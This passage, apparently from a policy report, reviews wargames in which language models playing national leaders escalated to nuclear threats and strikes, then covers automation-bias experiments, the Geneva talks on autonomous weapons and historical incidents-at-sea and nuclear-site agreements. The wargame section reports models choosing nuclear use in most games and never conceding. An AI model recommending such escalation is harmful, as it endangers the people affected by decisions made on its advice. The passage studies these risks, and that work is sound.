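The actions formed a ladder of 30 steps. Payne numbered them from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions, not the numbers. Eight steps below zero were concessions, up to complete surrender. Steps from 3 to 100 ran from diplomatic protests to all-out conventional war. Nuclear signalling began at 125, and the first nuclear strike, on a military target, came at 450. Heavier strikes followed at 575 and 725. At 850 a state threatened the enemy's cities, at 950 it gave a final warning, and at 1,000 it attacked the capital and other population centres.

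Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95%), his best-known figure. He counted every action at 450 or above as use, including 850 and 950, which are threats, so a model that jumped from conventional war straight to 850 would count as having used nuclear weapons without firing one. Payne mentions three cases where a state made such a threat before anyone had crossed the nuclear threshold, so the share of games with an actual strike may be somewhat lower. The next table shows how often each model reached each level in its 14 appearances, with a game against itself counted twice.

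| Model | Signalling (125+) | "Tactical use" (450+) | Threat to cities (850+) | All-out nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but Payne writes in his main text that the model had chosen levels 950 and 725 and that simulated accidents raised both moves to the top level. In some footnotes, however, he describes all-out war as the model's own choice. Any action at the nuclear levels had a 5 to 15% chance of being accidentally raised by one to three steps, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident.

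No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which made up about 7% of choices. After a nuclear action at 125 or above, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most between scenarios. In games without a deadline, it crossed the 450 line in one of six appearances and lost all four games against the other models. In games with a deadline, it crossed the line every time and won six of eight. Payne suspects that safety training gave the model a high threshold for escalation, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome, but he cannot check this from outside OpenAI. He also concedes that the deadlines came with different stories, so he cannot fully separate their effects. The deadline fixed the turn on which the game ended, so a losing side had no later turn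 in which to recover, but it did not hurry the model. A leader who believes that enemy missiles are about to destroy their country's missiles would see the choice in much the same way.

The models' forecasts also failed at dangerous moments. Claude and Gemini had seen GPT-5.2 threaten more than it carried out, and they expected this to continue. In one game, Gemini wrote in its assessment that the "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, but it still forecast only another threat. GPT-5.2 then made the move that ended in all-out war. A president might want decision support for just this task of predicting an enemy's reply.

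### How much the rules explain

A player who only wanted to win Payne's game had good reason to escalate. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a lead of five points won the game. Threats against cities gained little territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon. The rule for mutual destruction applied only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, so a side that launched alone could win.

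The briefings also encouraged escalation. In the first-strike scenario, Payne told both models that the side that struck first "will likely survive and dominate". In the regime-survival scenario, he told them that "all options must be considered". In other briefings, he warned that the state would lose its allies or its standing if it backed down. He did not describe a benefit from compromise in any of the briefings.

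Human experts might well have used nuclear weapons often under these rules too. Payne had no human players, so he compares the results with history, in which leaders faced real deaths and were not scored. He adds that eighty years without nuclear use may be partly due to luck, which makes history a less reliable basis for comparison than it seems.

The prompts alone don't seem to explain the results, because models given the same briefings played very differently. In the scenario about alliances, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while a 16-turn game between Claude and Gemini reached a threat to cities. In one game of the first-strike scenario, Claude opened by pulling its forces back, and wrote that it did so because confidence in the intelligence was only moderate. In another, Gemini launched an all-out attack by the fourth turn. So the choice of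 model matters as well as the rules, but these games don't show how often any of the models would recommend nuclear use under other rules.

Rivera and colleagues also accept that other prompts could have made the models in their games more or less escalatory, and that they did too little testing without conflicting goals. They had told the models that their actions had real consequences, and had given some nations the goal of changing the world order. They suggest that the models may have learned from a scholarly literature that is far more about escalation than de-escalation, but nobody has tested this in their experiments. Both 2024 papers also cite historical work by Emery, who found that early American attempts to replace human players with computer models led to more nuclear use. Those early programs had not learned from scholarly literature, and one suggested explanation is that such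 programs leave out the moral and human consequences of war. That explanation could also apply to a game that counts only territory.

### Would a model advise what it plays?

A model that fires nuclear weapons in a game would not necessarily advise a president to do so. In the games, the model played a leader trying to win. A model used as an adviser would get different instructions, much more information and perhaps further training on military material. Lamparth and colleagues argue that such training changes how likely a model is to make particular recommendations but doesn't guarantee what it will recommend. Results also don't carry over well from one version of a model to another. In the games by Rivera and colleagues, GPT-3.5 was among the most escalatory models and GPT-4 was among the least.

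Some evidence suggests that a company's models keep certain tendencies from one version to the next. Payne found parallels between his three models and older versions from the same companies, which had made nearly 32,000 decisions in an earlier study of the prisoner's dilemma, a simple game about cooperation and betrayal. Gemini played ruthlessly there too, and OpenAI's models were overly cooperative. Rivera and colleagues also point out that real military users would have to give a model goals and background, as the researchers did.

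The games are most useful for disproving assurances of safety, since a single game could refute a company's claim that its model would never recommend a nuclear strike. Twenty-one games cannot show how often the model would recommend one in a real crisis, and restraint in one game does not prove a model safe, as GPT-5.2's change of behaviour shows. This evidence is enough to justify keeping language models from ranking nuclear options, at least until someone can show that a given system behaves predictably when a briefing changes. It has little bearing on programs that distinguish a rocket plume from sunlight, because none of these experiments tested one.

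Payne writes that no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. The practical worry is that a person might follow the models' advice.

### How people treat machine advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of automation bias: acting on a machine's wrong advice, and failing to act because the machine gave no alert. People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, when they reject a machine's correct advice. For example, in 1988 the crew of the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that, according to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified as civilian.

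Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had tested both mistakes in 2022, in the experiment behind *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom, China and Russia (only city dwellers in the last two). Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI system then gave an opinion, and the person could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

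Experience with AI affected the results in a pattern resembling the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. A little familiarity with AI seems to make people trust it too readily, while greater experience brings their trust closer to what the system's reliability justifies. If that holds for governments, a short introductory course for officials might do more harm than good.

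In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where everyone could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0% of the time. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task and background in AI.

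Cadets also changed their answers less often overall. Kahn and colleagues report rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for the public in one part of the paper, and 6.5% and 11.6% in another. By either set of figures, cadets switched a little over half as often as the public.

The other mistake, rejecting correct AI advice, looks much more common. Kahn and colleagues report it in 44.4% of rounds among the cadets and 45.1% among the public. These figures are doubtful. The paper describes the rounds as ones in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but the totals are about as large as the number of all easy rounds with AI advice. Many of the apparent rejections may therefore come from people whose first answer was already right. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

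The researchers see the smaller automation bias among cadets as encouraging evidence for military education. It may be, but the comparison can't show that training caused the difference. The cadets were better at the task from the start, with 77% right in practice against 52% for the public. The public's score is hardly better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap in bias remained after a statistical correction for this. But background in AI did not predict the bias once the researchers controlled for group, so courses on AI may not be the reason. The two surveys were also three years apart, and the cadets were all at an American academy while the public came from nine countries.

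Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The description made little difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as well-judged trust, and outside the experiment it would be sensible. But in the experiment the description had nothing to do with whether the advice was right. The cadets were relying on someone else's assurance about the system, which is less reassuring because the false alarm Petrov faced also had his system's highest reliability rating.

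### What a human decision adds

Every round of the aircraft experiment would comply with a rule that only requires a person to decide, including the rounds in which people gave up a right answer because the machine gave a different one. Still, wrong advice usually did not change people's answers, so human judgement, at least among the cadets, was a real but imperfect check on the machine.

It worked in rounds where they could see the aircraft clearly. In the harder rounds, the researchers hid one of the three identifying features, and they left those rounds out of the comparison because nobody could confirm the answer by eye. An officer who sees only a program's summary of the sensor data is in much the same position as people in the harder rounds. Requiring that officer to approve the summary adds little unless the officer has another source to check it against.

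More accurate software does not remove the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Operators of a warning system that is right every day for ten years get very little practice in doubting it. The aircraft experiment may therefore understate the danger, since the advice there was often wrong. It also did not test the second form of automation bias, in which people fail to act because no alarm sounds, which in nuclear warning would mean missing a real attack.

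Senior officials may behave differently from cadets, in either direction, and Kahn and colleagues call for tests with mid- and late-career officers. The advice in their experiment was only a verdict on one aircraft, while a language model can give a president pages of plausible argument. The wargames don't show how such arguments would affect a leader, because the models in them acted on their own decisions and had no human leader to persuade.

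Human error can also make a good system worse. If software correctly attributes an alarm to sunlight, a frightened officer may overrule it. A rule that gives the person the last word allows this risk in order to protect against the machine's mistakes.

Kahn and colleagues also warn that procedures could call for staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. Training individuals would then help little, as was the case with the SAC controller who followed his instructions in June 1980. A government that promises humans will decide can still write such instructions.

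## The Geneva talks on banning autonomous weapons

Governments have also failed to agree on what human control means for conventional weapons, and they have been trying for much longer. Since 2014 diplomats in Geneva have discussed a rule on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. The person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). After twelve years the diplomats still have no rule, but they have agreed on some elements that one could contain and to keep working until 2028.

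The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Members add protocols to it on particular kinds of weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so a single member can block a new protocol.

### Twelve years of talks

The members put autonomous weapons on their agenda in late 2013, held informal meetings from 2014 and then set up a group of governmental experts, which first met in 2017. In 2018 the group still had not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, and the United States and Russia blocked treaty negotiations, according to Politico's *US, Russia block formal talks on whether to ban "killer robots"* (2018). "Any one state can block any progress," said Mary Wareham, who then coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles,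 which affirmed that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them, but did not restrict any particular weapon.

Members review the Convention every five years, and campaigners hoped that the December 2021 conference would open negotiations. That March, a UN panel had reported that drones in Libya might already have attacked fighters without an operator's instruction. Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021) reports that the conference agreed only to continue discussions. Russia and the United States were developing autonomous weapons and preferred a "code of conduct" to a binding agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*. Some campaigners began to consider negotiations outside the Convention, which was how willing states had earlier agreed to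 ban landmines and cluster munitions.

In 2023 the group agreed that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, which added little because such use was already illegal. The members also asked the group to work out the elements of an instrument by 2026, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group agreed on a text in early September 2026. When the members went into that November's review conference, they agreed on some of what a rule might contain but were still divided over whether it would be binding.

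### What to ban and what to regulate

Most supporters of a treaty want a two-tier one that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Many warships carry guns that can find and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves, and a total ban would cover these. Navies have relied on them for decades because no sailor could react in time, and hardly any government would give them up.

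The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects the user cannot predict. It would allow others within limits, and in 2021 it suggested restricting them to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, limiting the area and duration of their use, keeping them away from civilians and making sure that a person could intervene. The Stop Killer Robots campaign takes almost the same position. It wants to ban weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the others.

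The line between banned and permitted weapons is hard to apply because it depends on software. Under the ICRC's proposal, a drone that searches a few square kilometres for tanks, for half an hour and far from any civilians, would probably be legal. The same drone would be illegal if its software were trained to recognise soldiers instead, although it would look no different from outside. A designer can also build a drone that requires an operator to approve each strike but lets its owner turn that requirement off. A treaty would therefore have to separate banned from permitted versions of what may be the same program, and armies are unwilling to show such programs to their enemies.

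China would ban only a narrow class of autonomous weapons. Its 2018 position paper listed five basic characteristics of these weapons: they carry a payload large enough to kill, act without human control throughout the task, cannot be stopped once they have started, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and learn on their own in ways that go beyond what people expect. China later used much the same list to separate "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from "acceptable" ones. A ban on these terms would barely restrict China's armed forces, because no sensible commander would want a weapon that killed indiscriminately and could not be switched off. The ban would not cover an attack drone with an off switch, even if the drone chose its own human targets.

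The United States and several allies submitted draft articles in 2023 that also had prohibitions and regulations. The prohibitions covered weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, which states are already forbidden to use. A government can therefore endorse the two-tier structure without accepting any new limit on its weapons, so agreement on the structure is little indication of how near the members are to a treaty.

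### What the military powers want

Russia has been the most open opponent. In 2023 its delegate told the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, that Russia opposed any binding instrument and any moratorium. He argued that existing law was enough and that autonomous weapons could be more effective than human operators and make fewer mistakes, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The Vincennes crew's mistake over the Iranian airliner is an example in his favour. But to attack lawfully, an army must not only recognise a target but also judge whether the harm to civilians would be excessive, and better image recognition doesn't settle that.

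The war in Ukraine has given armies a more practical reason to want autonomy. Both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, and a drone that can finish an attack by itself doesn't need them. A state that renounced such drones while its enemy kept them would put its own soldiers at a disadvantage. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* reports that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called this a "prisoner's dilemma". Both sides might be better off if neither used the weapons, but each expects to do better by using them, whatever the other does.

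The United States supported the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons but opposed any process that might compete with the Convention. Its attitude hardened in 2025, when it voted against a broader resolution on military AI that it had supported a year earlier and warned of a "global governance regime" for a critical technology (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). It also voted against that year's resolution on AI in nuclear command, later numbered 80/23.

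In February 2026 the United States and China both declined to sign a declaration at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, part of a Dutch-led series on responsible military AI. The declarations in this series are not binding, so the two countries' objections go beyond the legal force of a treaty.

India voted against the 2023 resolution. Its delegate said the Convention was the right place to balance military necessity against humanitarian needs, and that a parallel process would duplicate the work. China, which abstained, also rejected a new discussion in the General Assembly and complained that the text confused "lethal autonomous weapons" with "autonomous weapons". Israel and Russia defended the Convention too.

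All these states can veto anything the Convention's members do, which gives them an obvious reason to prefer it as a forum. That cannot be the only reason, because Japan, Australia and Poland also preferred it while voting for the resolution. Poland's delegate argued that other forums often lacked the technical and diplomatic capacity. Russia pointed out that the group in Geneva includes the main states doing research on these weapons, which supporters of a treaty also have to take seriously.

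### The votes in New York

The General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block its resolutions, but they are not binding. The First Committee approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023, by 164 votes to 5 with 8 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against it, and China, Israel, Iran, North Korea and Türkiye were among the abstainers. The full Assembly adopted it that December by 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions. The resolution committed governments to very little, and its main request was that the Secretary-General collect their views.

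The Assembly adopted a second resolution in December 2024, by 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions, and called for consultations in New York in 2025. The committee approved a third in November 2025, by 156 to 5 with 8 abstentions, and this time the United States joined Russia in voting no. In October 2026, 163 states backed a committee resolution that called for negotiating an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

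These totals overstate the support for a treaty. Only about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The others could vote for more discussion, or for an "instrument" of unspecified legal force, without wanting to be bound, as the United States did in 2023.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for much more in July 2023, when he called on states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. The treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with the law of war, and it would regulate all other autonomous weapons. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes his target as only launching negotiations by the deadline. The members of the Convention neither concluded a treaty nor launched negotiations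 in time.

### How the 2026 conference ended

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations on a binding instrument. Russia began by objecting to the presence of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. Delegates had to meet informally, and the chair lost several formal sessions. On the Thursday, Russia demanded changes to the draft report, including to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons. Under the consensus rule, a state content with no treaty can prevent one by using up the time.

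The delegates also disagreed about how long negotiations should last. The ICRC and campaign groups wanted one year, while the United States proposed five. France looked for a compromise that would combine binding and non-binding provisions.

The conference ended past four in the morning on Saturday 21 November, after delegates had argued for hours over a few words. They agreed to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. The group of governmental experts will develop it and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante* (2026) describes an agreement to open formal negotiations, while Khaama Press writes that the states failed to launch any. "Elaborate" is vague enough to allow both readings, which is probably why both camps could accept it.

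News reports name Russia, the United States and Israel as the main opponents of binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and insisted that a binding treaty was still possible. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said the new mandate would help determine which weapons to ban and which to regulate, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

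Nakamitsu has some reason for optimism, because the members had never before agreed to draw up an instrument. But they will need consensus again in 2028, and nothing in the new mandate gives Russia or the United States a reason to change its position.

### A treaty without the military powers

These difficulties help explain why rival powers have turned to smaller promises. Two governments can promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear use without getting the consent of 126 others or defining an autonomous weapon. They also don't have to give up anything their armed forces want, whereas a ban on drones that hunt soldiers would deny several armies a weapon they are working hard to get. When UN members met in Geneva in 2026 to discuss military AI in general, they reached no consensus on any response, even a voluntary pledge. But many insisted that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons,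 the Arms Control Association (2026) reports.

Supporters of a broad treaty can object that such promises do not address most of the harm. No machine has decided to launch a nuclear weapon, but weapons with growing autonomy have already appeared in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. A promise between Washington and Beijing about nuclear launches does not protect civilians near the front from these weapons. The UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminals could get hold of autonomous weapons that target people. Campaigners also fear that governments will find these weapons much harder to restrict once every army has them.

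Their other argument is that a treaty can influence states that never join it. The record on landmines gives this some support. India, South Korea and Singapore have stayed outside the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. India told the First Committee in 2023 that it was observing a moratorium on exporting them, and South Korea said that it kept its own mines under tight control. Singapore has stopped exporting them indefinitely, but it took its first step in 1996, before the treaty existed, so the campaign against mines may have mattered as much as the treaty.

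The argument against a treaty without the main military powers is that it would change little where it matters most. Russia never joined the landmine treaty and has laid mines across much of eastern Ukraine. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, did join. The treaty restrained them for years, but they withdrew when they felt threatened by Russia. States that gave up autonomous weapons would face the same pressure to withdraw, probably sooner, because a software update may be quicker to arrange than a new supply of mines.

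Outsiders would also find it harder to shame a government for using autonomous weapons than for using landmines. A mine stays in the ground, where a journalist can photograph it, but a strike by an autonomous drone can look just like one that a pilot approved. Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack. A government accused of breaking the norm could therefore say that an operator had approved the strike.

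Even some supporters of a treaty would not join campaigners in negotiating one outside the Convention. Pakistan wants a new protocol on autonomous weapons, but it refuses on principle to support important treaties that states conclude outside the UN framework. Brazil, one of the seven states behind the 2026 proposal, was still criticising the cluster munitions treaty in 2023 as the product of a parallel process.

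The reply is convincing about a war between major powers, which would be little restrained by a treaty they had not signed, but weaker about the spread of these weapons to smaller armies and armed groups. Exports are easier to observe than the software in use at the front, because a manufacturer has to tell its customers what a drone can do. A treaty that made such sales disreputable could do some good without Russia or the United States. It would still have to influence the countries that sell drones, and two important exporters, Israel and Türkiye, abstained even on the mild resolution of 2023.

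## Agreements each side could observe: ships at sea, and India and Pakistan

Rival states were making small agreements about dangerous military behaviour fifty years before diplomats in Geneva began to discuss autonomous weapons. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the hotline, a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. In September 1971 they signed an agreement on nuclear accidents. Each promised to tell the other at once if an unexplained incident might set off a nuclear weapon, or if its missile warning system detected unidentified objects, when either event could create a risk of nuclear war. Each also promised to give notice before launching missiles beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

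Most of these promises depend on the honesty of the side that has the problem. A government whose warning computers fail decides for itself whether the failure is serious enough to report, and its rival may never hear of it. The agreement on incidents at sea, which the two countries signed in May 1972, is different because its rules cover how ships and aircraft behave near each other, which both crews can see.

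### The collisions and the rules of 1972

In the 1960s the Soviet Navy grew from a coastal force into an ocean-going one, and its crews began to harass the American fleet. The former US Navy lawyer Pete Pedrozo writes in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (2012) that low passes by aircraft, deliberate bumping and mock attacks went on for nearly a decade. American captains manoeuvred hard too. The destroyer Walker collided with Soviet ships in the Sea of Japan while trying to stop them from disrupting flights from an aircraft carrier.

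Those collisions happened on two consecutive days in 1967. According to Griffiths (2010), in *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building*, they caused only dents and damaged guardrails and were probably accidents, at a time when many Soviet captains had little experience handling ships at close quarters. The political reaction was much more dangerous. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, said that future guidance to American captains should include the possible use of weapons. Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, who commanded the Soviet Navy, replied that it was "not hard to imagine" what might happen if warships started shooting whenever they collided. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making another close pass at an American carrier, killing its whole crew.

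The United States had proposed talks that March, but the Soviet Union took until November 1970 to accept. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea* attributes the acceptance partly to President Richard Nixon's early push to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which persuaded Moscow that he was serious about arms control. According to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, the naval staffs needed only two nine-day sessions because they discussed practical matters and worked away from political attention. Gorshkov and John Warner, the US Navy secretary, signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

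The rules require captains to stay far enough from the other side's ships to avoid a collision and to keep out of the way of its formations. A ship that shadows another must not embarrass or endanger it. Crews may not simulate attacks on passing ships, launch objects towards them or shine lights on their bridges, and they must keep well clear of a ship that is launching or landing aircraft. They use agreed signals when they manoeuvre within sight of each other. Pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them. As a rule, each side gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft.

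When a captain breaks a rule, the other navy complains through the naval attachés in the two capitals. Delegations meet once a year to review the incidents. Naval officers, not career diplomats, run this process, which Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) considers one reason for its success. The first of these meetings led to a 1973 protocol that extended the ban on mock attacks to civilian ships.

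*We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how the annual review meeting went ahead in 1980 despite alleged Soviet violations. That April, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the American landing ship Harlan County was watching a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. The United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days, and two more incidents followed. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the meeting. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the meeting was the place to seek redress for violations, and that the Soviets might treat a postponement as a breach. The American delegation went to Moscow on time but declined the more lavish entertainment.

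The meetings changed how crews behaved. John Lehman, the navy secretary, said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at a review, "those practices stopped". The Soviets also complained about how American fighters approached Soviet bombers, and the Americans changed their procedures.

### Why the agreement has no numbers in it

The agreement does not limit how many ships either navy may have. Griffiths explains that limits on navies have usually failed because countries with different coastlines, economies and alliances need different fleets, and because warships also have peacetime jobs such as showing the flag and policing fisheries. To limit fleets in 1972, negotiators would have had to decide how many Soviet submarines equalled one American carrier. Rules of conduct avoided that question because the same rule could apply to both navies, whatever ships they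 had.

The agreement also sets no minimum distance between ships. Soviet negotiators wanted fixed distances, but the Americans refused because these would have hampered American surveillance and given captains a limit to argue over. The meaning of "well clear" therefore depends on the judgment of experienced sailors. This vagueness did less harm than it might have elsewhere, because sailors of all countries learn to recognize a dangerous approach, and they could settle disagreements at the annual meeting.

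Submerged submarines fall largely outside the rules. Russian diplomats later proposed a similar agreement on submarines, but American officials declined, according to Inside Defense's *U.S. Officials Decline Russian Proposal to Extend INCSEA to Subs*. Submarines are useful because their location is secret, and a navy could hardly complain that one had come too close without revealing that it could track that submarine.

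### How much the agreement achieved

Pedrozo cites an estimate that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. In October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides in the Yom Kippur War, and no serious incident occurred. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

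Relations between the superpowers also improved in the early 1970s, and Soviet captains were gaining experience, so the agreement does not fully explain the early decline. But Lehman made his remarks in the 1980s, when relations were bad again. The agreement faced a harder test in September 1983, the month of Petrov's false alarm. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, Soviet ships tried to interfere with American and Japanese recovery operations, and the United States protested through the agreement's procedure. In the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016), Admiral Sylvester Foley recalls telling the Soviets to "cut it out" and says "they did".

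The agreement did not prevent deliberate confrontations. In 1988 two American warships sailed through Soviet territorial waters off Crimea to assert a right of passage, and two Soviet warships bumped them. Leaders on both sides had ordered these actions. Griffiths points out that the crews could talk to each other throughout, and that admirals discussed the incident frankly at the annual review four months later. The admirals' recommendations helped the two governments settle the legal dispute the following year.

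War on the Rocks' *Crowded Skies and Turbulent Seas* counts some 2,900 incidents between NATO and Russian forces from 2013 to 2020, with the number rising over time. This total can't be compared with the 40 a year of the 1970s, because it covers the whole alliance and about 85% of the incidents were aircraft intercepting other aircraft, often routinely. Still, it is a reminder that rules for encounters between rival forces don't make those encounters less frequent.

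### Trying the model with China

In January 1998 the United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which set up regular talks about safety at sea but contained no rules for captains or pilots. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft about seventy miles off Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The damaged American aircraft landed on Hainan, where China held the crew for eleven days, until the US ambassador negotiated their release. Griffiths concludes that the agreement did nothing to prevent or resolve the incident. Officials discussed it under the agreement months later, in Guam in September and in Beijing in December.

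Many officers and scholars thought a copy of the 1972 agreement would do better. Pedrozo, who had worked on the 1998 talks, thought it would be a mistake. His most convincing argument is that the Soviet and American navies both wanted to sail anywhere on the high seas, so they argued only about how to behave there. China, however, objects to foreign military surveys and surveillance in its exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast, while the United States insists that the law allows them. A rule on how far apart to stay would not address the main dispute, which is whether the United States may carry out these activities there at all.

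Pedrozo also doubted that such rules would apply to the right ships. In March 2009, five Chinese vessels surrounded the American surveillance ship Impeccable. Only one belonged to the navy; two were government patrol vessels and two were cargo ships. The cargo ships' crews tried to snag the cable the Impeccable was towing, then stopped in front of the American ship. An agreement between navies would not have covered the cargo ships.

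He also objected that China's navy was too small to deserve treatment as an equal, but it now has more ships than any other.

The United States and China eventually signed two memoranda in November 2014, one on giving notice of major military activities and one on behaviour when ships meet, and added rules for aircraft in 2015. The memoranda are political commitments, and Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* calls the two countries' understandings ambiguous and voluntary. One memorandum provides for a yearly assessment of incidents. On paper, therefore, the two countries had most of what had worked between the United States and the Soviet Union.

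Dangerous encounters continued nonetheless. In 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the American destroyer Decatur in the South China Sea. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky interceptions of its aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. These are American counts, and China disputes the blame. In June 2023 its defence minister, Li Shangfu, said the best way to avoid incidents was for foreign military ships and aircraft to stay away from China's waters and airspace.

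Communication also failed when the Americans most wanted it. Kurt Campbell, a White House official, said in 2021 that the few times the United States had used its hotlines to China, they had rung for hours in an empty room. China suspended the maritime talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. His ministry said that shooting down the balloon had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue.

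In *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), from the Washington research institute CNAS (Center for a New American Security), former submarine officer Tom Shugart argues that China treats such links as a reward for better American behaviour. The American view is that they are most useful when relations are at their worst. The channel for AI incidents announced in September 2026 could run into the same disagreement. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, regards that channel as a confidence-building measure and not as arms control.

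Rules can also limit a clash they fail to prevent. China and India have several agreements to reduce tension on their disputed border, but their soldiers killed one another there in June 2020. They fought with fists and clubs instead of guns, and Shugart thinks the agreements may have reduced the number of deaths. Since then, he reports, cooperation has continued to break down, and some Indians regard the agreements as nearly meaningless.

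### India, Pakistan and the list of nuclear sites

India and Pakistan, which have fought several wars, agreed on 31 December 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Pakistan feared that India might do the same to its uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta. The agreement covers reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and other places that hold significant amounts of radioactive material. Every 1 January, the two governments exchange lists of these sites with their latitude and longitude.

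India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every year since 1992. They did so again on 1 January 2026, less than eight months after they fought each other from 7 to 10 May 2025. *Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear Installations and Facilities* (2026), from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, confirms that officials handed over the lists simultaneously in Islamabad and New Delhi. It was the 35th consecutive exchange, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026). Rediff's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations* (2026) says relations were in a "deep freeze" at the time, though the governments also exchanged lists of each other's prisoners that day.

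Each government can see whether the list arrives, but nobody inspects the sites to check that it is complete. In the first exchange, each side reportedly left out an enrichment plant. The arrangement can tolerate some such cheating, because a government that hides a site also gives up the other side's promise not to attack it.

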